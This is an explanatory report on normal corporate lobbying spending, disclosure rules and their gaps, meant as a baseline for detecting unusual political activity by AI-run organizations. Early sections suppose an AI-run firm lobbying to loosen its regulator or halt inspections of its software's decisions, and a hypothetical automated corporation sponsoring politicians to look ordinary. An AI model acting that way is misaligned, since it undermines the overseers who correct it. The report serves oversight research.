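# Normal levels and returns of corporate lobbying as a baseline for detecting unusual political activity by AI-run organizations

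## Why judging a firm's political activity requires a baseline

Corporate lobbying is companies' attempts to influence laws and government decisions, mostly by giving information and arguments to the officials responsible. It is legal and routine. Companies and other organizations spent about $5.3 billion lobbying the US federal government in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Companies commonly lobby the agencies that supervise them. Banks lobby bank regulators, for example, and drug makers lobby the agencies that approve drugs. This practice makes it harder to tell whether an organization run largely by AI systems is still doing what people want, because political activity is one of the things researchers suggest checking.

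Suppose that an AI-run freight company doubles its spending on lobbying the agency that licenses its trucks, from $200,000 a year to $400,000. The company's software may have begun trying to loosen the supervision that keeps it in check, or the agency may be rewriting its licensing rules, leading every freight company in the country to hire extra help. An agency official who notices the increase cannot tell which from the company's spending alone. It would help to know how much a human-run freight company of the same size would have spent that year.

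### What lobbying is

*Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013) defines lobbying as the transfer of information, in private meetings, between interest groups and politicians or their staff. The information can be a statistic, a forecast, an argument, a commitment or a threat. Politicians want it because their positions affect their re-election, their promotion and the policies they care about. A company can often tell them, for example, how many local jobs a bill would create or destroy. Companies lobby regulatory agencies in much the same way. Lobbying expenditure is the money a firm reports spending to influence legislation or government decisions, excluding election spending.

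A company can put lobbyists on its own payroll, hire an outside firm, or pay dues to a trade association that lobbies for a whole industry. Large corporations are more likely to lobby in their own name. Most small ones lobby only through associations, and de Figueiredo and Richter list several reasons: a small firm cannot afford the fixed costs of a lobbying office, it has little political influence alone, and its issues may come up only occasionally. A company with trade secrets at stake may also prefer its own staff to outsiders. Disclosure rules treat these routes differently, so the choice affects what an observer can see.

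Election donations go to a candidate, a party or a campaign group, whereas lobbying money pays for salaries, offices and research, and none of it passes to the politician. Organized interests in the United States spent $3.5 billion on lobbying the federal government in 2012, compared with roughly $750 million a year on campaign contributions through political action committees and similar groups, so an observer who watched only donations would miss most of the money. A payment to an official in return for a decision is a bribe, and an overseer needs no baseline for bribes because even one is an offence.

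### AI-run organizations

An AI-run organization is a firm or agency in which AI systems make most operating decisions, including those on political activity. Most companies that build AI do not qualify, because people run them. An overseer is a body with authority over an organization, such as a regulator, a legislature or a court.

The legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a fully automated "personless corporation" before the technology for one existed. *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems* (2025) recounts how it would pass a kind of Turing test for companies, in which outsiders could not tell it from a normal one. It would reinvest its profits and sponsor friendly politicians at the right moments. In this thought experiment, political spending helps the corporation look ordinary.

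Real firms are a long way from this. Perhaps the closest case is Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup whose network of AI agents, called Steve, runs three small online businesses that Skyfall bought. A human owner still sets the direction and approves the most important decisions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*). One business's monthly revenue has risen by 127.7%, another's is still about 3% below its level at purchase, and the third business is too new to judge. Two of the agents once got stuck passing a website update back and forth because neither took responsibility for it. Skyfall planned for AI to oversee pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations while human involvement gradually shrank (Gil, 2026, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*).

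Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models on real-world tasks, went from an AI-run vending machine at the offices of the AI developer Anthropic to AI-run stores and cafes within about a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). In its San Francisco shop, an agent named Luna picks the goods and sets the prices, and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the chief executive. But people did the legal groundwork. Accounting Today, which carried the same story, reported that Andon Labs took on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, obtained the permits and gave Luna a $100,000 budget. The shop had lost around $13,000 by the time of the story. At HurumoAI, a startup the journalist Evan Ratliff founded as an experiment, AI agents hold almost every post, but Ratliff shares the top job with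 one of them (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*).

These ventures are tiny, and tiny firms seldom lobby in their own name, whether people or AI run them. Larger businesses have given AI much less control. In a KPMG survey from the first quarter of 2026, cited by Fortune (2026), 14% of businesses were deploying AI agents and 9% were coordinating several of them across workflows. The freight company with its own lobbying budget is therefore hypothetical for now. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) treats whether a firm could compete without human oversight as a question of technical feasibility, with boards of directors remaining essential as long as people can do some tasks, including monitoring, as well as machines can.

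### Why influence over an overseer might be a sign of drift

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any sudden seizure of power. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can run without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI systems can do that work, institutions depend less on people, which weakens an important reason to look after them. Companies that profit from replacing people can then use their growing wealth to shape policy through lobbying, campaign donations or corruption, and favourable policy makes them wealthier still. None of this requires a plot by the AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track the share of major corporate decisions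 that AI systems make, the amount AI systems spend unsupervised, and the part they play in lobbying.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the scenario and a related account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. But the narrower concern about lobbying could be valid even if the rest of the scenario is wrong.

Kulveit and colleagues write about whole societies, so applying their argument to a single company takes a further step. Outsiders rely on a regulator to correct a company that has gone wrong. Employees can also act as a check by refusing an instruction, resigning or talking to a journalist. A company with hardly any employees has less of this protection, so correcting it depends more on the regulator. If its AI systems have drifted from what the owners and the public want, weaker supervision will help them carry on, whatever they have drifted toward. Efforts to weaken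 the regulator therefore deserve closer attention than efforts to win a road-building contract.

People who are more relaxed about AI-run companies also rely on overseers. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, accepts that successful AI-run companies would accumulate resources, but answers that humans will keep the power to vote, to elect representatives and to regulate AI. That answer depends on the independence of the representatives and regulators, which a rich company might spend its resources to weaken.

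Ordinary companies have the same motive, however, which makes the proposed sign less reliable. Kulveit and colleagues observe that many companies have successfully lobbied governments against the public interest, and they cite the tobacco industry's decades-long campaign. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects AI developers, which are led by people, to lobby against restraints on AI development much as they already lobby against regulation, possibly using their own AI systems to help sway public opinion. A company run by a profit-seeking board and one run by a drifting AI system could therefore lobby for the same things in the same way.

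A hypothetical example shows why the baseline matters. Suppose 100 of 10,000 AI-run companies have drifted, and 60 of those 100 double their lobbying in a given year. If 30% of the sound companies (2,970) also double theirs because it is a busy year for new rules, an official who investigates every doubling will look into 3,030 companies and find drift in 60, or about 2%. If only 2% of the sound companies double theirs, the official will look into 258 companies and find drift in the same 60, or about 23%. The drifted companies behave the same way in both cases, so a doubling is more than ten times as likely to indicate drift in the second case only because fewer sound companies double their lobbying.

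Even a well-founded suspicion does not prove that a company has captured its regulator. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns away from the public interest and toward its own. They ask anyone who alleges capture to identify the public interest, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused part of the shift. Much of the literature fails this test. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him to leave the new federal railroad commission alone because it would come to share the railroads' views as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, although it contains only a prediction by a man with a stake in the matter.

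Carpenter and Moss admit that so strict a standard may miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are currently the more common mistake. Barnett leans the other way on AI, arguing that governments should act before the evidence is clear because nobody can identify the points of no return in advance. The two positions are easier to reconcile if a warning requires less evidence than a verdict. An anomaly here means activity that departs from the baseline by more than a stated threshold. It gives an overseer grounds to ask questions but does not prove wrongdoing.

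### What a baseline has to supply

A baseline is the level and pattern of activity expected of an ordinary organization in the same circumstances. To be useful to the official at the licensing agency, it has to include how much organizations normally spend, how widely they vary around that level, how their spending changes over time, and its usual purpose or payoff.

Suppose the official finds twenty freight companies of similar size, all with human managers. If they spend $380,000 a year on average, the AI-run company has done little more than catch up with them. The official also needs to know how much their spending varies. A company that spent $800,000 would stand out sharply if nearly all of the twenty spent between $350,000 and $410,000, but it would barely warrant an inquiry if their spending were scattered between nothing and $2 million. Doubling spending is also much less odd in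 the year of a new licensing law, when half the industry has done the same, than in an uneventful year.

The purpose of lobbying can matter even when the amount spent is ordinary. Suppose the other companies are all lobbying for a lower licence fee, which would save each of them $1 million. The AI-run company spends as much as they do, but it asks the agency to stop inspecting the records of how its software makes decisions, and those inspections cost it $10,000 a year. Commercial gain does not explain that spending well. The official would have to ask the company about its reason, which may still be innocent, such as a fear of leaking trade secrets.

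A baseline describes what is ordinary, but ordinary political activity can still be harmful. At the height of the tobacco industry's lobbying campaign, a cigarette maker that spent as much as its rivals would have looked normal compared with them.

Payoff is the hardest of these things to measure, and two errors are easy to make. One is to confuse the average return, which is the total benefit divided by the total spending, with the marginal return, which is the benefit of one more dollar. Suppose a company would gain a tax break worth $1 million by spending $100,000 on lobbying, and one worth $1,050,000 by spending $200,000. If it spends $200,000, it gets back an average of $5.25 per dollar, but the second $100,000 brings in only $50,000, or 50 cents per dollar. An observer who looked only at the average would think the extra spending was good business, when it actually lost money and needs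 some other explanation.

The other error is selection bias, which arises because firms that lobby differ from firms that do not in ways that also affect the outcome. Suppose that ten companies out of a hundred have a sound legal claim to a $1 million tax refund, which the tax office would pay if they filed the form. All ten hire lobbyists anyway, and the other ninety, which have no claim, hire none. A researcher who compares the two groups will conclude that lobbying is worth $1 million, although the ten would have received the refund without it. De Figueiredo and Richter suspect that this problem is pervasive in real data. Only about a tenth of the interests that could lobby do so, and if the rest stay away because they expect no return, estimates that ignore this will be too high. They add that the effect of lobbying is hard to identify when spending and outcomes stay constant. If a group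 spends $100,000 on lobbying every year and wins a $1 million government contract every year, nobody can tell whether the lobbying secures the contract until one of the two amounts changes.

No study has measured a baseline for AI-run organizations, and none could, because there are only a few shops and websites to observe. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), a proposal on legal personhood for AI systems, still lists among its open questions how AI-directed companies perform compared with human-managed ones and how regulators respond to them. All the evidence on normal lobbying comes from firms run by people. That evidence is still useful, because an overseer would want to judge an AI-run firm against human-run ones. Kulveit and colleagues point out that many of the large social systems they would like to monitor have no external reference point. A single AI-run freight company,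 however, can be compared with its human-managed competitors, as long as enough of them remain.

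## What the lobbying registers record and what they miss

Nearly every figure for ordinary corporate lobbying comes from forms that lobbyists and their employers fill in about themselves. In the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) requires them to register and report quarterly. In Brussels, they join the EU Transparency Register, which the European Parliament, Council and Commission share. An official who wants to compare an AI-run freight company with its human-run rivals would start from records like these, but some differences in the figures come from the filing rules rather than the companies' behavior.

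### Who has to register in the United States

A company must register if it employs a lobbyist and expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, according to the Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). An outside lobbying firm must register separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying. Both limits took effect on January 1, 2025, and Congress requires them to be adjusted for inflation every four years. The company limit was $12,500 in 2013, according to a notice from the U.S. Senate, and $14,000 before the latest increase, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025). A company spending $15,000 a quarter therefore had to register if it began in 2024 but not if it began in 2025.

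The LDA defines a lobbyist as a person who makes more than one lobbying contact for a paying client or employer and who, over any three-month period, spends at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying activities. A lobbying contact is a spoken, written or electronic message to a covered official that tries to influence government decisions. Lobbying activities include these contacts and the research and planning behind them. Because the definition of a lobbyist refers to individuals, it is unclear how the law treats advocacy by software.

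People can do substantial lobbying work without meeting this definition. The Clerk's guidance describes a law firm where one lawyer contacts officials but spends only 15% of her time for the client on lobbying, while a colleague spends 25% of his time for the client on lobbying but contacts no officials. Neither is a lobbyist under the definition, so the firm need not register for that client, however much the client pays.

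The list of covered officials matters even more to a regulator. It includes members of Congress and their staff, the president and the president's office, the top tier of each agency, political appointees in confidential or policy roles, and generals and admirals. It leaves out most senior career civil servants. The freight company could telephone the career manager who runs truck licensing every week without making a lobbying contact. The calls would count as lobbying activity only if they supported a lobbying contact with a covered official. Messages the company must send under a licence or permit do not count as contacts either.

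A missing filing is therefore weak evidence that a company does not lobby. A company with its own lobbyist can spend up to $64,000 a year without registering. The limit applies to each legal entity separately, and a parent company does not add its subsidiaries' lobbying to its own. In theory, ten subsidiaries that each spend $15,000 a quarter could spend $600,000 a year in total and file nothing. The guidance allows a parent that actually controls the lobbyists to register as their employer, but an observer who finds no filing cannot tell whether one was required.

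### How filers count the money

Registered companies report their total lobbying expenses within 20 days of the end of each quarter. They tick a box if the total is under $5,000 and otherwise round it to the nearest $10,000. The freight company spent about $50,000 a quarter before doubling its budget, so rounding can shift its figure by at most 10%, and the doubling would show clearly. But a smaller registered company that went from $14,000 to $16,000 a quarter, a rise of 14%, would appear to have doubled its lobbying from $10,000 to $20,000.

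The total is a good-faith estimate, and companies can arrive at it in different ways. The Clerk of the House suggests that a company might ask its professional staff to track the share of their time they spend lobbying, then apply the average to its budget. Or it might report the whole budget of its Washington office, plus any lobbying costs from elsewhere. Suppose two companies each have a Washington office that costs $500,000 a year and spends 60% of its effort on lobbying. One could report $300,000 and the other $500,000, and both would be following the rules.

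Filers can also choose between definitions of lobbying. Method A on the quarterly form uses the LDA's definition. Charities can choose Method B and businesses can choose Method C, which use definitions from tax law. Unlike the LDA's definition, these include lobbying of state governments and "grassroots" lobbying, which means urging the public to contact officials. They also cover fewer officials in the executive branch.

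A company that spent $100,000 on lobbying Congress, $150,000 on lobbying state governments and $50,000 on advertisements urging voters to call their representatives would report $100,000 under Method A and $300,000 under Method C. The company must use one method for a whole calendar year but can switch the next, so a jump in January may reflect a change of method, which an observer can check by looking at which box the company ticked.

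Adding up reports may also count the same dollar more than once. A company with its own lobbyists must include what it pays outside lobbying firms and the part of its trade association dues that pays for lobbying, but the firms and the association file their own reports as well. Suppose a company spends $10,000 on its own staff and $7,000 on an outside firm. After rounding, the company reports $20,000 and the firm reports $10,000. Adding the two gives $30,000 for $17,000 of lobbying.

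The remedy is to use the company's own report where there is one, and to add up the outside firms' reports only where there is not. But a company's own report includes executives' time and association dues, whereas an outside firm reports only its income from the client. A company that hires its first in-house lobbyist and registers may therefore show a sudden increase in spending, partly because its report now includes costs it was already paying.

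The timing of reported income can also mislead. Where the law permits a lobbying firm to work for a success fee, the firm reports the fee in the quarter it earns it. It may have done the lobbying months earlier, when its reports showed income of less than $5,000.

In their reports, filers list issue areas, specific issues, bill numbers, and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. They give one dollar total for the quarter, not broken down by issue, and do not have to say which outcome they wanted. The guidance's model entry for a defence spending bill names only the provisions on environmental restoration. Two freight companies on opposite sides of a bill about software inspections could therefore describe their lobbying in the same words.

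### How accurate the American reports are

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checks a sample of lobbying reports every year. Its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) covers 101 quarterly reports drawn at random from the 71,497 that lobbyists filed for the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. GAO left out reports that showed no activity or less than $5,000. It interviewed each filer and asked for documents to support the main entries.

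Filers could document the dollar amount in an estimated 94% of reports, and the reported figure differed from the documents by $10,000 or more in only about 2% of those. They could document all the issue areas in 87% of reports and all the individual lobbyists in 80%. Among reports that listed lobbying of federal agencies, they could document every agency in 81%, with a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. An estimated 22% of reports may not have properly disclosed a lobbyist's previous senior government or congressional job, close to the 21% that GAO found a year earlier. Filers amended nine of the 101 reports after hearing from the auditors.

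GAO's 2015 audit found that filers had rounded only 69% of amounts correctly, according to a summary by the compliance company State and Federal Communications (2024). These mistakes have little effect on a baseline built from large companies, since an error of $10,000 hardly changes a budget of several million.

The 94% figure is reassuring about bookkeeping, but the auditors were comparing reports with the filers' own papers. The law does not require GAO to check whether filers left out some of their lobbying, or to look for people who should have registered and did not. Enforcement also mostly catches people who are already on the register. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate notify lobbyists who miss a report and refer those who do not respond to the US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia.

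The office had received 12,391 referrals for the filing years 2016 to 2025, and by December 2025 the missing reports had been filed for about 46% of them. Violations of the LDA can carry a civil penalty of up to $200,000 or, on criminal conviction, up to five years in prison. Officials did not tell GAO of any civil or criminal action against a lobbyist under the act in 2025, so a company that stayed off the register that year would have faced little risk of punishment.

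Estimates of unregistered lobbying rest on expert judgement. James Thurber, a political scientist at American University, suggested in 2014 that about 100,000 people were working as lobbyists in Washington, when roughly 12,000 had registered. He put the industry's true annual revenue at more than $9 billion, almost three times the reported total. Much of the difference could be legal, given the 20% rule and the narrow list of covered officials. The estimate is too rough to correct any one company's figures, and there is no reason to think that every industry leaves the same share unreported. Comparisons between companies would still be valid if unreported lobbying were a constant multiple of reported lobbying, but they fail when one company uses registered lobbyists and its rival uses "strategic advisers" who stay below the 20% threshold.

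### The EU Transparency Register

The EU register has a weaker legal footing because it rests on an agreement between institutions, not a law. The Parliament and the Commission created it in 2011, and the Council joined in 2021. The institutions cannot impose fines under the agreement, but they withhold certain kinds of access from lobbyists who have not registered.

Special Report 05/2024 from the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, examined how the EU's lobbying register worked between 2019 and 2022. Commissioners, their personal staff and directors-general, who head the Commission's departments, could meet only registered lobbyists, but lower-ranking officials had no such restriction. The Parliament required registration for long-term access passes and for speaking at committee hearings, but only recommended that its members meet registered lobbyists. Unplanned meetings,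 unscheduled telephone calls and emails did not count as meetings in any of the three institutions. A company could therefore lobby the EU institutions entirely by email without needing to register, whereas under US federal law an email to a covered official is a lobbying contact.

The financial data are coarser than the American data. Companies that represent their own interests estimate their lobbying costs once a year and choose a band, such as €200,000 to €299,999. A company could raise its spending 44%, from €205,000 to €295,000, and stay in the same band. The annual figure also would not show a surge that lasted one quarter. Lobbying firms instead report their revenue from each client, and organizations that do not represent commercial interests report their total budget. Before the 2021 agreement, every registrant had to estimate its lobbying costs, so some series measure something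 different after it.

The auditors tested all 12,653 entries in the register as of October 5, 2022. They looked for incomplete and inaccurate data and compared the entries with the Commission's payment records. They found duplicate registrations, inconsistent or incomplete financial data, and blanks in compulsory fields.

They also examined 100 registrants more closely, choosing ones with warning signs such as missing data or costs out of line with the number of staff. Because of this selection, the sample can't be used to estimate an error rate for the whole register, but it does show gaps in the secretariat's checks. The secretariat's software flagged inconsistent entries, but staff did not follow up the flags systematically and kept poor records of their checks.

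The EU register's secretariat had the equivalent of about ten full-time staff in 2022. It checked about 34% of registrants a year on average, and between 2019 and 2021 it removed 24% of those it checked because they were ineligible or had failed to update their data. Removal is the main penalty available, sometimes with a ban on returning of up to two years, whereas Germany can fine a lobbyist up to €50,000 for deliberately breaking its registration rules. Between 2019 and 2022 the secretariat removed 990 lobbyists a year on average, nearly all after its own quality checks or for not updating their entries on time. Only six removals in that period followed a complaint and an investigation. The European Ombudsman found maladministration by the secretariat for failing to investigate meaningfully, according to CDE Almería's *Lobbying lawmakers EU audit reveals transparency blind spots*.

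Removing lobbyists from the register can also damage the data. One lobbyist in the auditors' sample was removed in May 2020 after missing its annual update and registered again in June. The secretariat gave it a new number, and everything under the old number disappeared from the public website. Anyone tracking that lobbyist would have seen a new registrant with no history.

The institutions have since widened the record of meetings. From November 2023 the Parliament required all its members to publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists. A Commission decision of December 2024 extended the duty to all staff in management posts. Neither change improves the spending estimates. The auditors had asked the secretariat to check every registrant at least once every three years and set a deadline of the end of 2025. The institutions had until July 2025 to review the agreement.

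Errors were still easy to find in early 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU's lobby league table* (2025), which the campaign group compiled with its German counterpart LobbyControl, began with 175 registrants that declared spending of €1 million or more as of February 8. At least 12 of the figures, about 7%, seemed implausibly high. These included the entries for the lift maker KONE, the Federation of Employers of Ukraine and the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts. The groups removed a thirteenth entry because it seemed to be wrongly classified as a company.

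These are the campaigners' judgements, and some of the figures may be right. The method also catches only overstated spending. A registrant that spent €1 million but declared €100,000 by mistake would not appear on the list, and Corporate Europe Observatory suspects several active corporate lobbies of under-reporting. Still, even a few false entries can badly distort a small comparison. If nineteen companies spend €50,000 each and a twentieth mistakenly declares €2 million, the group's average is €147,500, so an AI-run company spending €140,000 would look normal despite spending almost three times as much as each of the nineteen.

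### Matching companies to their filings

A researcher who wants to compare lobbying with revenue has to link each company in a financial database to its lobbying reports, mostly by name, which is difficult. For example, GAO's list of sampled reports includes Merck KGaA, a German company, and its subsidiary EMD Millipore. A search for "Merck" would miss the subsidiary and might include Merck & Co., an unrelated American drug maker.

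The same list includes "WK Kellogg Co (FKA Kellogg Company)", where FKA means "formerly known as". This label is wrong. The old Kellogg Company renamed itself Kellanova in 2023 and spun off its North American cereal business as WK Kellogg. Anyone who relied on the label would attribute years of the larger company's lobbying to the smaller one, whose spending would then appear to collapse without explanation.

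Mergers cause similar breaks, and intermediaries can obscure who is paying. When one lobbying firm hires another, the second firm names the first as its client "on behalf of" the company that is paying. When companies lobby through a coalition, the coalition is the client, and its members are named only if they contribute more than $5,000 in a quarter and help direct the lobbying. In one of the guidance's examples, an organization pays an association $30,000 a month for lobbying, shares its priorities and answers occasional questions, but need not be named in the association's filings.

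Even careful matching can leave it unclear whether a company lobbied. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.* (Conway, Hall and colleagues, 2026) looked for lobbying reports from 836 companies that had belonged to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at some point between 2008 and 2025. It found at least one report for 651 of them, or 78%. Some of the other 185 presumably did not lobby, but others may have stayed under the reporting threshold, lobbied through an association or filed under a name the search missed. A baseline that enters all 185 as zeros will make ordinary lobbying look rarer than it is.

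### Political money outside the lobbying registers

Companies can also try to change policy by influencing who gets elected. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter election finance rules, reports in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums to spend on elections if they act independently of candidates, and to "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. Donors included OpenAI, Anthropic, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

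For 2024, OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying and Anthropic $720,000, or about $2.5 million together. The election money covers a later period and a wider set of donors, so the comparison is loose, but even ten times that lobbying total would be only about a seventh of the election money. A figure for the whole industry would be harder to produce, because Google and Meta lobby on many subjects besides AI and report only one total per quarter, so nobody can separate out the AI share.

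The LDA requires registrants and their lobbyists to report twice a year their donations to federal candidates, officeholders, party committees and leadership PACs, which are funds that politicians control. They don't have to report donations to super PACs under this rule. An observer would have to look for those in the election commission's records, and might never find a donation to a dark money group. An executive's personal donation would not appear under the company's name in either set of records.

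Lobbying registers omit campaign contributions, but lobbying figures are a partial guide to them. Conway and colleagues found that companies that spend more on lobbying also tend to give more to campaigns. The registers also omit public statements on divisive issues such as climate change and abortion, and the link between these statements and lobbying spending is much weaker. An AI-run company with a modest lobbying budget could therefore be politically active in ways that appear only in other records.

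| Baseline question | US reports under the LDA | EU Transparency Register |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company lobby at all? | Yes if it has registered; a missing filing proves little | Yes if it has registered; much lobbying needs no registration |
| How much does it spend? | To the nearest $10,000, under one of three methods | Within a band, by the company's own estimate |
| Does spending jump around an event? | Visible by quarter | Mostly hidden in annual figures |
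| Whom does it approach? | Chambers of Congress and agencies, but not named officials | Published meetings with senior officials and members of Parliament, partly on other websites |
| What does it want? | Issues and bill numbers, but not the outcome it seeks | The main proposals and policies it targets |
| How does it compare with similar companies? | Well for large spenders, after matching names and removing double counts | Roughly, after removing implausible entries |
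| How much does it spend on elections? | Some donations, in separate reports; no gifts to super PACs | Not covered |

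## How lobbying spending is spread across firms and rises with size

The share of American companies that lobby the federal government ranges from under 1% to nearly 80%, depending on which companies a researcher counts. In *Economic Concentration and Political Advocacy, 1999-2017*, McCarty and Shahshahani (2021) compared the number of organizations lobbying in each sector with the number of firms there, and found about five lobbying organizations for every 1,000 firms on average. Most firms are small, and small firms that lobby mostly do so through associations.

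Companies listed on the stock market are larger than other companies and lobby more often. Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra (2013), in *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying*, followed 3,260 US companies that stayed listed throughout 1998–2006 and found that only 10% lobbied at least once in that period. Hossein Dad and Nguyen (2024), in *Lobbying, Innovation and Aggregate Productivity*, found that 14.7% of listed companies lobbied in a given year between 1999 and 2020. Lincoln (2020), in *Power Law Lobbying*, studied 1,711 companies listed in every year from 1998 to 2015. About 24% lobbied in a given year, and 45% (776 companies) lobbied at least once. Conway and colleagues found lobbying reports for 78% of companies that had belonged to the S&P 500.

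| Study | Companies covered | Share that lobbied | Yearly spending of those that lobbied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerr and colleagues | 3,260 listed throughout 1998–2006 | 10% at least once | Mean $475,000, median $164,000 |
| Hossein Dad and Nguyen | Listed companies, 1999–2020 | 14.7% in a given year | Mean $1.24 million |
| Lincoln | 1,711 listed throughout 1998–2015 | 23.6% in a given year, 45.4% at least once | Mean $1.92 million, median $0.40 million |
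| Conway and colleagues | 836 in the S&P 500 at some point, 2008–2025 | 78% at least once | — |

The gap between 10% and 45% arises partly because a company has more chances to lobby in eighteen years than in nine, and because companies that stay listed for eighteen years tend to be large. These differences may not explain the whole gap. Ten percent of 3,260 is about 326 companies over all of 1998–2006, whereas about 400 companies in Lincoln's smaller sample lobbied in an average year, and most of Lincoln's companies should also have qualified for the earlier study. Lobbying became more common after 2006, but the two teams may also have matched company names to lobbying reports differently.

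Drope and Hansen (2006), in *Does Firm Size Matter?*, note that scholars of corporate political activity have consistently used samples of entirely or mainly large firms. An observer has to compare an AI-run company with firms of similar size. It would be rare for an AI-run online shop to lobby in its own name when compared with other shops of its size, but an AI-run company large enough for the S&P 500 would be slightly unusual if it did not lobby.

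### Why firms that lobby keep lobbying

Kerr and colleagues find that a listed company that lobbies in one year has a 92% chance of lobbying the next. The figure is above 80% in every main industry and above 88% in every fifth of lobbying companies ranked by sales. In a typical year, 96% of lobbying spending comes from companies that lobbied the year before. In Lincoln's sample, companies that were already lobbying in 1998 still accounted for 69% of spending in 2015.

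Kerr and colleagues attribute much of this persistence to the costs of starting to lobby. A new firm has to find lobbyists, teach them its business, learn the rules, identify its allies and opponents, and win officials' trust. After that, it has a reason to keep lobbying even in a quiet year, because if it stopped, it might have to repeat those steps later.

In a simplified version of their model, a company that did not lobby last year starts only if

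π + δ(V₁ − V₀) ≥ F

π is the profit from lobbying this year, after paying the lobbyists, and F is the one-off cost of starting. V₁ is the company's expected future profits if it lobbies this year, V₀ is the same if it does not, and δ discounts both because they come later. A company that lobbied last year has already paid F, so it continues as long as the left side is at least zero.

Suppose starting to lobby costs $100,000, and lobbying on this year's licensing bill would earn a freight company $60,000. A company that already has lobbyists goes ahead, but a newcomer that expects no further bills stays out because it would lose $40,000. If next year is quiet and lobbying would lose $20,000, the first company may still continue, provided it expects another bill soon. Two companies with identical interests can therefore behave differently for years because one happened to start earlier.

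But persistence alone does not show that starting to lobby is costly. A defence contractor sells to the government every year and would probably lobby every year even if starting were free. Kerr and colleagues therefore estimate how much lobbying last year raises the chance of lobbying this year, after controlling for sales, employment, research spending, import competition and each firm's lasting traits. They estimate an increase of 65 percentage points with one method and 44 with another, which tends to understate the effect in a study of only nine years. An earlier draft of *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2011) put the effect at 88 points.

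All these estimates suggest that past lobbying matters in itself, but they vary widely. They also cannot separate the cost of starting from the benefits of experience, since either would keep a company lobbying. Two other findings fit both explanations. When the government cut the number of visas for skilled workers in 2004, companies that already lobbied began lobbying on the issue, while affected companies that did not lobby mostly still did not. Companies that began lobbying and kept it up typically spent $74,000 in their first year and about $200,000 a year in later years.

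Starting to lobby is much rarer than continuing. Even if every lobbying company in Kerr and colleagues' sample had begun after 1998, first-time starts would have averaged only about 1.25% of companies a year. A change in the issues a company lobbies on is a weaker sign of unusual activity, because 60% of companies that lobbied in two consecutive years changed the set of issues they reported.

### How uneven the spending is

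Lobbying spending is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few companies account for much of the total. General Electric, the biggest spender in Lincoln's sample, spent $578 million between 1998 and 2015, more than twice as much as the tenth-ranked company, Altria. More than 100 of the top 150 companies spent less than a tenth of General Electric's total.

McCarty and Shahshahani (2021) found that the top 1% of 42,066 lobbying organizations accounted for 54% of lobbying spending between 1999 and 2017, and the top 20% accounted for 93%. These organizations include trade associations, charities and others as well as firms. Lobbying spending is more concentrated than household wealth in the United States, where the top 1% of households hold 39% of the wealth and the top 20% hold 78%.

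Many of the same organizations are top spenders year after year. The yearly top 100 lists for those 19 years could have included 1,900 different organizations, but only 239 appeared, 29 of them every year. McCarty and Shahshahani (2023) also report in *Testing Political Antitrust* that the list of top spenders changed little in response to major events or new laws.

The amounts are less certain than the rankings. McCarty and Shahshahani (2021) put General Electric's spending at $428 million over 1999–2017, about a quarter less than Lincoln's figure, even though their period is a year longer. Both studies use the same public filings, so the difference must come from how the researchers matched and added up the reports. A company could seem to spend a third more than a rival only because the two figures came from different datasets.

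### Power law or lognormal

To say how unusual a large budget is, an observer needs to know how quickly companies become scarcer as spending rises. Lincoln's answer is a power law, in which the number of companies spending more than a given amount falls by the same proportion each time that amount doubles. To test this, Lincoln ranks companies by spending, with the largest at rank 1, and fits a straight line to the logarithms:

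ln(rank) = a + b × ln(spending)

The estimated slope, b, is about −0.36, so each doubling of the amount should leave about 22% fewer companies above it (2^−0.36 ≈ 0.78). The line accounts for 82% of the variance in the logarithm of rank (R² = 0.82).

That is weaker support than it seems, because rank always falls as spending rises, so many kinds of distribution do well on this test. For example, a perfect lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the amounts follow a bell curve, would also give an R-squared of about 0.82.

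Lincoln then adds the square of log spending, which lets the fitted line bend, and R-squared rises to 0.97. The slope is about −0.20 at the median budget of $0.40 million but −0.56 at $10 million, so companies become scarce faster as spending grows. The evidence points toward something nearer a lognormal, at least across the whole range of spending, although Lincoln treats the bend as a slight departure from a power law. Unlike a power law, which gives a straight line, a lognormal bends in this direction, and a perfect one would have an R-squared of about 0.99 on the same test.

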